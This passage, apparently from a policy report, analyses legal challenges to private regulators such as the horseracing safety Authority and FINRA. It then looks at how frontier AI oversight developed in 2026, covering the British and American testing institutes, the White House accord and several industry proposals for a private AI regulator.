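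It also mattered that Oklahoma and the other challengers had brought a facial challenge, which succeeds only if a law is invalid in every possible application. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), the Justice Department's defense of the Act, gave an example of a lawful application. The Authority limits how often a jockey may strike a horse with the riding crop. It could penalize a jockey after watching video of a race, and the FTC could then watch the same video and decide for itself. The Authority's decision would then in effect be only a recommendation.

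The Fifth Circuit ruled against the enforcement powers again on June 11, 2026. Duncan, who wrote the opinion, argued that enforcement is the whole process of investigating, searching, charging and fining, and that the Authority can finish all of it before the FTC has any say. If the accused settles, the FTC may never review the case. He compared the Act to a city that lets private car enthusiasts pull over and ticket speeding drivers while the mayor reviews the fines, and said everybody would agree that the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit.

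He also rejected the idea that the FTC could solve this by writing rules, because Congress gave the Authority the power to investigate and sue, and an agency can't reassign powers given by statute. The SEC can investigate and enforce FINRA's rules itself, withdraw FINRA's recognition and remove its directors for cause. The FTC lacks these powers over the Authority. The opinion expressly left open whether FINRA's own arrangement is constitutional.

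The Fifth Circuit seems to have the better argument on lawsuits. The Act lets the Authority sue for a court order without asking the FTC before or after, and even the Sixth Circuit gave some weight to the objection to this power, though it put off the question because the Authority had never filed such a suit. The Fifth Circuit's argument about investigations is harder to accept in full, because a regulator that needs an agency's permission to open each inquiry would do little that the agency could not do itself. A new statute could avoid most of the dispute by expressly letting the agency stop an investigation or a lawsuit.

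### Alpine Securities and the timing of review

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* raised a narrower version of the same question. In 2023 FINRA began a fast-track case to expel Alpine, a Utah brokerage that it accused of violating an earlier disciplinary order. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, and an expelled firm generally can't keep dealing with the public, so Alpine could have been out of business by the time it won an appeal.

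In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that Alpine was likely to succeed in showing that this violated the private nondelegation doctrine. The court barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to ask for review had run out, but it did not stop FINRA from holding the hearing. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests a workable compromise in which a private regulator may investigate and reach a decision, while a penalty that would destroy a business has to wait until the supervising agency has had a chance to review it.

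NERC's penalties already work somewhat like this. They can't take effect until 31 days after NERC files them with FERC, which can also enforce the grid standards itself. NERC's rules may be its weakness, because FERC can send a standard back or order NERC to write one but cannot rewrite it directly. That limit is closer to what the Fifth Circuit objected to in 2022.

### The petitions before the Supreme Court

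On August 10, 2026, the Authority asked the Supreme Court to hear an appeal from the Fifth Circuit, and the FTC did the same four days later. In May, Oklahoma and its allies had appealed the Sixth Circuit's decision. Sauer and colleagues urged the justices to take the Fifth Circuit cases and hold Oklahoma's until they had ruled on those.

In September, Supreme Court Report, a website that estimates the odds that the Court will hear a petition, gave the FTC's petition a 62 percent chance, compared with about 4 percent for a typical paid petition. *Justices To Decide If General Acquittal Bids Preserve Appeals* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the justices agreed on Friday, December 4, to hear an unrelated criminal appeal. As of December 5, there was no public sign that they had acted on the horseracing petitions.

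The Act is still in force in most states. The Fifth Circuit suspended its own ruling, but separate litigation has kept the Authority out of Louisiana and West Virginia. *HISA Federal Litigation Update* (D'Angelo, 2026) explains that Texas has not joined the scheme and its tracks cannot send broadcasts of their races to bettors in other states, while Louisiana's tracks can because a court order protects them.

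The Authority is private, but it has still been held to the law that governs public agencies. It originally charged fees that depended partly on a track's prize money. Churchill Downs, which runs the Kentucky Derby, sued over a bill of roughly $2 million. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that the fee formula had to meet the standards of federal administrative law and that it was arbitrary. The Authority now charges by the number of horses that start.

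### Who appoints the directors

Gulf Coast Racing, another challenger, argues that the Authority's directors hold their posts unconstitutionally because nobody in government appoints them. The Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint officers of the United States with the Senate's approval, although Congress may let the president alone, the courts or department heads appoint lesser officers.

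The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument using a test from *Lebron* (1995), a case about the passenger railroad Amtrak. Under that test, a corporation is part of the government if the government created it by a special law, to pursue government objectives, and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Authority failed all three parts. By contrast, the PCAOB, the audit board whose members the SEC appoints, is part of the government for constitutional purposes, even though Congress called it private in its statute.

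Cato, a libertarian think tank, filed a brief against this reasoning. According to its *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, courts should ask what power the directors hold, not whether their corporation is private, because otherwise government could escape the Constitution by giving its powers to a corporation. Duncan answered that the private nondelegation doctrine already prevents this, since it bars government from giving power to a private body that no agency supervises. That answer is fairly convincing if courts apply the doctrine as strictly as the Fifth Circuit does, but weaker under the Sixth Circuit's reading, which lets a private body do much more on its own.

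Oddly, much depends on a Delaware filing made weeks before the Act. But the test gives designers two reasonably safe choices. A body can be private, with a public agency controlling its rules and penalties, or governmental, with leaders appointed by the right officials. A body is likely to lose in court if Congress creates it and an agency appoints most of its leaders, but it calls itself private to avoid federal rules.

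### What Trump v. Slaughter changes

Supervision by an independent agency used to give a private regulator some distance from the White House. Congress let the president fire FTC commissioners only for cause, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without claiming cause. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents can fire members of independent agencies at will, according to Law360's *Justices Strike Down Humphrey's Presidential Firing Limits*. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. The law firm MoloLamken expects regulatory policy to shift more when administrations change.

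The FTC supervises the Authority, so a president who dislikes a horseracing rule can now replace the commissioners with people who will rewrite it. A president could presumably do the same to FINRA's rules through the SEC and to NERC's through FERC. The agency powers that make a private regulator constitutional, such as the power to change its rules, also let a president control it.

However, the president still cannot fire the Authority's directors. They choose their own successors, and the FTC cannot remove them. Congress can no longer give that much protection to the members of an agency such as the FTC, so lawmakers might be tempted to put sensitive technical work in private bodies. Private bodies would lose this advantage if the Supreme Court accepted Gulf Coast Racing's argument. Absorbing a private body into the government would also end the advantage, because its staff would then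 work for officials whom the president can fire.

Somin (2026), in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, raised the possibility that some agencies are themselves now unlawful, if Congress created them only on the understanding that they would be independent. This outcome seems unlikely because courts usually try to save the rest of a statute when they strike down one part, but a new law could guard against it by stating which provisions should survive.

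### What government needs before it can take over a private body

The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 prohibits an agency from establishing or acquiring a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically authorizes it. In the 1990s, the FCC had an industry association set up two corporations to run subsidies for schools, libraries and rural health care. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in 1998 that the FCC had exceeded its authority. The FCC later moved the two corporations' work to the private corporation whose role the Supreme Court approved in *Consumers' Research*.

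But an agency whose existing statute already covers the work may not need to acquire the corporation. It can instead hire the corporation's people, obtain its records and adopt its methods, as the Bureau of Air Commerce did with the airlines' control centers in 1936.

The agency does need money from Congress, because the Antideficiency Act bars it from spending or committing money before Congress appropriates it. It also can't assume it will inherit the outside body's income, since dues and fees that an agency collects normally go to the Treasury unless a law lets the agency keep them. An agency also needs legal authority to accept gifts, including foundation grants. A general statute lets the Commerce Department accept gifts of property to help with its work.

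Staff are probably the hardest thing to transfer. Most permanent federal jobs require open competition, with a preference for veterans, so an agency usually can't promise jobs to a whole private team. Federal personnel rules do let the government keep the employees of a private enterprise it takes over. Agencies can also use direct hiring for scarce skills, or borrow people for a few years from universities and some nonprofits. But most federal jobs are open only to US citizens and nationals, and staff may not work on matters that affect their own investments. The main federal pay scale is capped just below $200,000 a year. Congress has let the SEC set its own higher scale and could do the same for another agency.

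A foundation cannot solve the pay problem by topping up federal salaries, because Congress banned this in 1917 and the ban still applies. An agency also may not accept voluntary services unless a law allows it or an emergency threatens life or property. But it can generally accept free work from someone who promises in writing never to ask for pay, if no statute fixes a salary for the job. These rules are meant to stop agencies from running up bills that Congress never approved. They also prevent an outside body from quietly staffing a government office, as the Rockefeller Sanitary Commission did in the southern states.

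### Antitrust before there is a statute

The law often treats a private regulator with no statute behind it as a group of competitors making agreements. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good purpose is not a complete defense. In the 1930s a guild of dress designers tried to stop the copying of its members' designs by refusing to sell to shops that stocked copies, and it enforced this policy with inspectors, hearings and fines. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled the scheme illegal, partly because the guild was acting like a private government.

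Standard setters can be liable for what their volunteers do. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after volunteers with ties to one manufacturer used an interpretation of the society's boiler code to suggest that a competitor's safety device was dangerous. A 2004 law reduced the damages that registered standards organizations can face, but it did not exempt them from liability.

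Public supervision offers more protection from antitrust suits. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to apply antitrust law to the exchange's fixed commissions because Congress had given the SEC power over them and the SEC was using it. Nobody has that protection before a statute exists. Publishing a safety standard or testing a product is usually low-risk, but it is much riskier for rival firms to agree not to release a product, or deal with a company, until a private body approves. AI developers would want advice from the Justice Department before making such an agreement about new models. The department can state in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a plan.

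### A checklist for a lawful transfer

Some of these steps apply only to a body that will stay private, and others only to a takeover.

1. Decide whether the body will be private or governmental before anyone incorporates it, and choose its directors accordingly.
2. Find out whether an agency already has legal power over the work. If it does, it may need only money and staff. If it doesn't, or if it plans to acquire the corporation itself, it needs a new law.
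3. If the body stays private, write the agency's powers into the statute. The agency should be able to change rules, stop investigations and lawsuits, enforce the rules itself and withdraw recognition. The most serious penalties should wait for its review.
4. Fund the supervising agency as well as the regulator. An agency without technical staff can hold all these powers and still be unable to use them.
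5. For a takeover, secure the appropriation before the transfer date, and have Congress say whether the agency can keep fees and accept gifts.
6. Settle hiring authority, pay, citizenship and conflicts of interest while the outside body's staff still have jobs there. Otherwise the best of them may leave.
7. Adopt the outside body's standards through the agency's own rulemaking, normally with public notice and comment. They do not become federal regulations just because the staff have moved.
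8. Say what happens to existing certificates, open investigations and appeals. Britain's fertility authority let licensed researchers continue until it had assessed their projects.
9. Check that the body's contracts allow it to hand over confidential records. An external evaluator that tested a company's products under a non-disclosure agreement may otherwise have to leave its most useful data behind.
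10. Until the law takes effect, keep membership voluntary and have antitrust lawyers review any penalty that members impose together.

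## The British and American AI institutes: building quickly inside government

In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute, a public office that would test the most capable AI models. Neither government waited for a new law, and both institutes were testing unreleased models within about a year. They are the best evidence that technical oversight can start inside government and still grow quickly. Britain's institute now has more than 100 technical staff and a growing budget, but the American one lost two directors in 2026 and had stopped publishing its research by November of that year.

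### From taskforce to testing in ten months

The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023 and gave it £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June and later reported that the science department had employed one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. In November the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and by February 2024, about ten months after the taskforce was announced, the institute was testing models before their release. By comparison, the aircraft insurers of the 1920s, working outside government, took 16 months to go from forming an association to requiring registration.

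The institute could start this quickly because it did not regulate anyone. It needed money, staff and cooperative developers, and ministers could provide the money and create the posts without a new law.

The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, recruited many of its staff from the industry it was going to test. It lists senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its technical staff and says it can "operate like a startup". Hiring researchers from frontier labs was one of its official performance targets under both Conservative and Labour prime ministers, according to *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance (Winter and Bullock, 2026). The institute has advertised senior technical posts at up to about £145,000 by adding a special allowance to normal civil service pay. That is only about the ceiling of the main American federal pay scale, and private companies can offer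 many times more, so pay was probably not the main attraction. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, described its staff as people who had "answered the call".

The British institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026. The technology industry's trade association, techUK, had asked for an increase and called this one "a welcome win" in its *Budget Bytes*.

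The institute publishes much of its work. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations, and in June 2026 it released more of its testing software for anyone to use. It also runs a fund for outside research on AI alignment, which had reached £27 million by February 2026 with help from partners, according to the AI Security Institute. In July it warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If so, a testing office with a small budget may miss dangers even if its staff are excellent.

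### What the British institute cannot do

The institute cannot stop a release or make a developer hand over a model. Developers give it early access under voluntary agreements. In 2026, a committee of MPs identified the lack of legal powers as a critical weakness, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

The committee wants a regulator, separate from the institute, that could demand independent checks, pause risky training and block deployment. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk the public should accept. This would answer Hadfield and Clark's objection that engineers have no special right to make that choice. Developers may also be more open with testers who can't punish them, though probably less so if the testers pass everything to a regulator that can.

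Voluntary access proved unreliable in the autumn of 2026. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The institute disclosed in a letter published in September that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume any arrangement is permanent.

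Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argues that a law forcing developers to submit to tests could make things worse. Britain has no major frontier developer of its own, so American companies might keep their models out of the country. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* quotes him saying that having "no one to regulate" is as bad as having developers and no regulation.

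He has a point, but the size of the risk is unclear. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain, compared with the United States. In the European Union, which has a binding AI law, the figure was 11 percent. The difference suggests that regulation reduces a country's access to models, though not by much. But these figures describe products on sale, and a developer could react differently to compulsory testing before release. A British law would also have done little to help in September, when the pressure to withhold models came from the White House.

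The government has since sought a limited legal power. On October 19 it tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, with detailed regulations to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith worries that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to order tests. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information after an incident in which someone loses control of an AI agent. His company monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial reason to want a stronger law. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her, so its reach will probably depend on the regulations.

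### The American center

The US AI Safety Institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before release. That November it and its British counterpart published a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US institute now also works with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*.

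In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary publicly described its earlier mission as "censorship" (Wallsten, *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, 2026). In the fall of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI.

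The American center's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Watney's estimate of $84 million for a fully capable center is therefore close to what Britain already spends.

In April 2026 the center's new director, Collin Burns, lasted only days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House had him removed after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites an official who said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then became acting director, and the center still had no permanent leader in early November.

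Yet the center's work became more important over the same months. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would let the government see top models up to 30 days before release. The center helps test the models. The order expressly did not require licenses.

The Commerce Department soon went beyond requests and, on June 12, used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice, as Ball had argued in June.

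Neither the center nor the British institute can block a model. But the center belongs to a government that has shown it can, and a developer will bear that in mind when the center asks for access. INPO, the nuclear industry's private inspectorate, had the same advantage because the NRC stood behind it, but Britain's institute has had nothing comparable.

The public cannot see how well the American system works. The center stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The administration also would not disclose details of the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

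Control of the center has meanwhile moved toward the White House. In the spring, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage it. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that by October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior staff to work under them. It attributes the plan to trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department. ABC News reports that some critics fear the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

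### Government control and political support

The two institutes started in the same month, both sit inside a government department, and neither has legal power over developers. Yet one has eight times the other's budget, and only one still publishes. Being inside the state can't explain these differences, which have more to do with how much each government wanted the work done. For example, British ministers treated hiring from frontier labs as a sign of success, while the White House treated experience at such a lab as a reason to remove a director.

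Britain changed its institute's leaders too. At the end of 2025, Beaumont had been director for only a few months. By November 2026 the directors were de Zoete and Burnikell, who wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). But the British institute kept publishing, so turnover alone does not explain the American institute's silence.

Being inside government made the American center easy to redirect. The administration could rename it, choose its head and share its management with the White House without asking Congress. British ministers have similar control over their institute, which is part of the science department. So far they have mostly used that control to increase its funding.

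An institute inside government can also get a response from people in power within days, which few private evaluators could do. In late November the British institute warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. He repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee on November 30, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and the institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

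Access to models depends partly on location, because the American government has power over companies based in the United States and Britain does not. Independent evaluators have no guaranteed access either, as the MPs' committee heard, so moving the British institute outside government would not have solved its problem in September. A private body could have kept publishing after the White House lost interest in publishing, but only if its agreements with developers allowed it.

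### The case for radical optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to learn about AI and build expertise now, and to put off most regulation until they know more. They call this "radical optionality" because it aims to keep as many choices open as possible. Charlie Bullock works at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization.

Their argument has four premises. AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them. A technology of that scale, with military uses, will need some government oversight. Government needs years to prepare, so it has to start before the systems exist.

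The essay proposes measures that place only a light burden on developers. Companies would publish their safety policies and privately send more sensitive information, such as internal test results, to a federal agency. Independent auditors would later check whether companies were following their own policies. The law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even if nobody had broken a law. Winter and Bullock also want Congress to fund the American center and establish it in statute, and they oppose overriding state AI laws before a federal law exists to replace them.

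Some of this would be little work for companies. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Companies suggested changes to the rule but did not object to the basic idea. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is that governments would spend almost unlimited money and effort on preparation. They argue that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless would be worth taking if it had a 5 percent chance of making the transition to such powerful AI go better. This is a good argument for giving a testing office $84 million instead of $10 million, but a poor guide to choosing between measures, because a great many ideas have a 5 percent chance of helping and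 skilled staff are much harder to find than money.

One objection Winter and Bullock address is that an agency with the capacity to regulate may look for reasons to use it. They answer that most of their measures gather information and give officials little power to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They take more seriously the danger that a government could use its control of AI against its opponents, so they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals.

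They also respond to people who would rely on private regulators. Like Weil, they argue that government would need its own experts to supervise such bodies, and they point out that Ball's plan and Hadfield and Clark's plan both assume a highly competent office would do the supervising.

### Are government institutes too fragile?

Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, doubts that this kind of expertise is safe inside government. In his March 2026 paper, he argued that new government bodies are politically fragile and that those that survive become almost impossible to reform. The two institutes are his main examples of fragility. He described the American one as dismantled and repurposed within 18 months, and thought something similar had happened to the British one when the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025.

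Events in the United States have since strengthened his case. The center went through two directors in the four months after he wrote, then stopped publishing. But "dismantled" overstates what happened. The center still tests models for five major developers, and Congressman Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to make it a permanent part of NIST. Another proposal would make it the agency that supervises a private regulator.

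Wallsten's case is much weaker for Britain. The new name may have signaled a narrower mission, but the institute has since received more than three times its original funding. It has also survived a change of governing party in 2024 and a change of prime minister in July 2026. It has not yet faced a government that opposes its work, so nobody knows whether it would survive one.

Outside organizations can be fragile too, as Wallsten's own examples show. Oxford University closed its influential Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 for reasons other than funding or the quality of its research. In his view, the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and largely fund, tends to produce consensus instead of findings that would make its funders uncomfortable.

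He proposes a small independent institute with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of about $12 million a year, slightly more than the American center gets. Donors would give it an endowment they could not take back, and it would be far from any political capital. This would probably protect it from a hostile administration. But it would study how governments and companies behave, which doesn't require access to their models, and would have no authority over anyone. It could complement a testing institute but not replace one.

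Britain's record supports Winter and Bullock on the value of building expertise early. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, cites the institute's early successes as evidence. Government built the capacity without any obvious harm to innovation, and the industry's trade association lobbied for more of it. The record fits their fourth premise less well. Ministers got from an announcement to testing models in only ten months, but legal authority is taking far longer. More than three years after the taskforce began, ministers still have to ask developers for access, and the institute has now told them that control may fall behind.

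Radical optionality could make that gap worse. Wallsten cites the political economist Steven Callander, who describes regulation of a new industry as a race in which policymakers try to learn enough to act before the industry becomes powerful enough to shape the rules in its own favor. Winter and Bullock would pass some laws early, but mainly to gather information. Britain hasn't passed even laws of that kind. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained that ministers' autumn promises on AI placed no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*.

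The American government acted abruptly. Winter and Bullock had warned that an unprepared government might regulate clumsily once alarmed. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June may be an example, although Financial Express links it to a dispute with the Pentagon, and the government has released too little information for outsiders to judge.

A statute would make the American center harder to close, but it wouldn't guarantee independence, as the SEC's changes to the audit regulator in 2026 showed. A legal duty to publish test results might matter more than permanent status, because outsiders could then tell whether the center was still doing its job.

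## US frontier AI in 2026: proposals and first steps toward a private regulator

By early December 2026, no private regulator of frontier AI had opened in the United States. A few nonprofits tested models when developers let them, and six companies had each promised the White House to hire an outside auditor. Three of them were also planning a shared standards body. Developers, officials and a legal researcher had proposed at least six versions of a permanent regulator, most modeled on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers.

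### What external evaluators do now

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests how well AI models complete long tasks without human help, especially in software. It is funded by donations and does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free model access and computing. This avoids most of the conflict of interest that Weil sees in certifiers paid by developers, but METR still depends on developers for access. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR said in its report that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication.

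The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on how to audit AI companies but does not sell audits. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. Its donors include current and former employees of frontier developers. AVERI has proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest roughly matches today's tests, in which evaluators get limited access, and the highest would be strict enough for rival governments to rely on in a treaty.

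In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). That would be a large improvement on testing one release at a time, but Anthropic made the promise alone and can withdraw it. Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers sign multiyear agreements covering both money and access, including access to models they use only internally, so that a company could not quietly drop either.

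### The White House accord

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the arrangement.

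The accord had no dates. On December 3 the companies met the president's AI task force and accepted some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

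This order is odd because the auditors are due a month before the standards they are supposed to check. They have no deadline for finishing.

Each company picks its own auditor, and the accord requires no license or government approval. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because each company decides what its controls are intended to do, a company with weak controls could pass. Six auditors may also end up checking six different sets of standards, which would make the companies hard to compare. INPO, by contrast, inspected every nuclear plant itself and ranked them.

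If a company fails its audit, the board committee is supposed to make sure the problem is fixed, but the accord sets no penalty. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. In October, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave the task force a role in enforcing the pledge. The FTC, whose chairman helps lead the task force, can pursue deceptive claims. It might be able to act against a company that falsely told customers it had kept its promises, but it would be punishing the false claim rather than the unsafe model.

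The audits could still be useful. A director who has read an auditor's warning can't easily plead ignorance later, and shareholders or courts might eventually obtain the report. The accord also acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. The task force's report to the president on AI's risks and opportunities is due about February 1, 120 days after he announced the task force and just after the second set of deadlines.

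### The standards body that three developers want

The accord treats each company as responsible for its own technology, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want a common body. According to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, they were discussing one by mid-September, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against it. OpenAI confirmed the work the next day. By the end of the month, the three companies had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

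The developers first wanted federal oversight but decided to go ahead alone after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, citing The Information). Their proposed body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a member that broke its rules. The companies were still considering whether it should test models itself, partly because people in the industry doubt that the federal testing center has the expertise or money to examine the newest systems. They had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about leading it.

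There was no public sign of a launch by early December. On December 4, executives from several AI companies joined King Charles III at Buckingham Palace to introduce a set of principles for AI. The principles create no institution, and their backers did not design them to shape regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

If the Standards Authority opens as planned, it will be a clear example of an outside body founded by industry, with no law behind it and no protection from antitrust law. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and warn that even the accord's promise of regular meetings on standards could create antitrust problems. Without Meta, the Authority would be setting rules that one of the largest American developers could ignore. The airlines had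 a similar problem in 1935, and the government solved it by restricting other pilots' flights. The current government has shown no interest in doing the equivalent for AI.

### Six designs for a regulator

Three developers published plans in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed strengthening the federal testing center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic (2026) proposed a government agency with power over unsafe models. According to Quartz (2026), Amodei compared AI with aviation, cars and medicines, which all have binding safety rules. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) called for a federally supervised private regulator, called a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO.

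In July, Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, published his own proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, for a standards body with independent technical experts on its board. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed it within a day or so, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Bloomberg then reported, in a story carried by Claims Journal (2026), that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan after developers complained that the government was slowing releases case by case. The most detailed design is in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* by Mark Thomas (2026), a Harvard Law School graduate who once worked at the White House budget office. It describes a self-regulatory organization (SRO) that every frontier developer would have to join.

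| Design | Who is covered | Who pays | Supervisor | Power to stop a release | Route to mandatory rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Makers of the most capable models | Congress | None; the federal center does the testing | None | Required testing once the center has enough staff and money |
| Anthropic | Developers above size and training thresholds | Not settled; perhaps public or pooled funds for evaluators | A federal agency, which regulates directly | Yes, perhaps only through a court | A statute from the start |
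| Google | Developers of frontier models | Industry | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another department | Unclear | Audits of procedures, later audits against common standards |
| Hassabis | Labs whose models reach set benchmark scores | Mostly industry | Federal, agency not named | Yes, once testing is required | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release, then required |
| Bessent plan | Not public | Not public | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Not public | Not public |
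| Thomas | Anyone with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations | A levy on computing providers | An agency built from the federal center | Yes | Voluntary agreement, purchasing conditions, statute |

OpenAI's plan gives government the least power over a release. The center would test a model and recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release it, then publish the findings and its response. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The deadline is meant to stop a slow agency from holding up every product. But without a much larger budget, the center might miss many deadlines, and the most capable models could then be released untested. OpenAI also argues in the blueprint that democratic governments must set the rules, which is hard to reconcile with letting the company that profits from each release decide whether to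 go ahead with it.

Anthropic's framework would let an agency fine a developer, ban further releases until the developer fixed a violation, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. In the version with the most safeguards, the agency would have to go to court and show one of four listed violations, such as a missing evaluation, an unqualified evaluator, or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Its own view of the danger would not be enough, so the choice of evaluator would matter a great deal. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, which would largely answer Weil's complaint about developers hiring their own evaluators.

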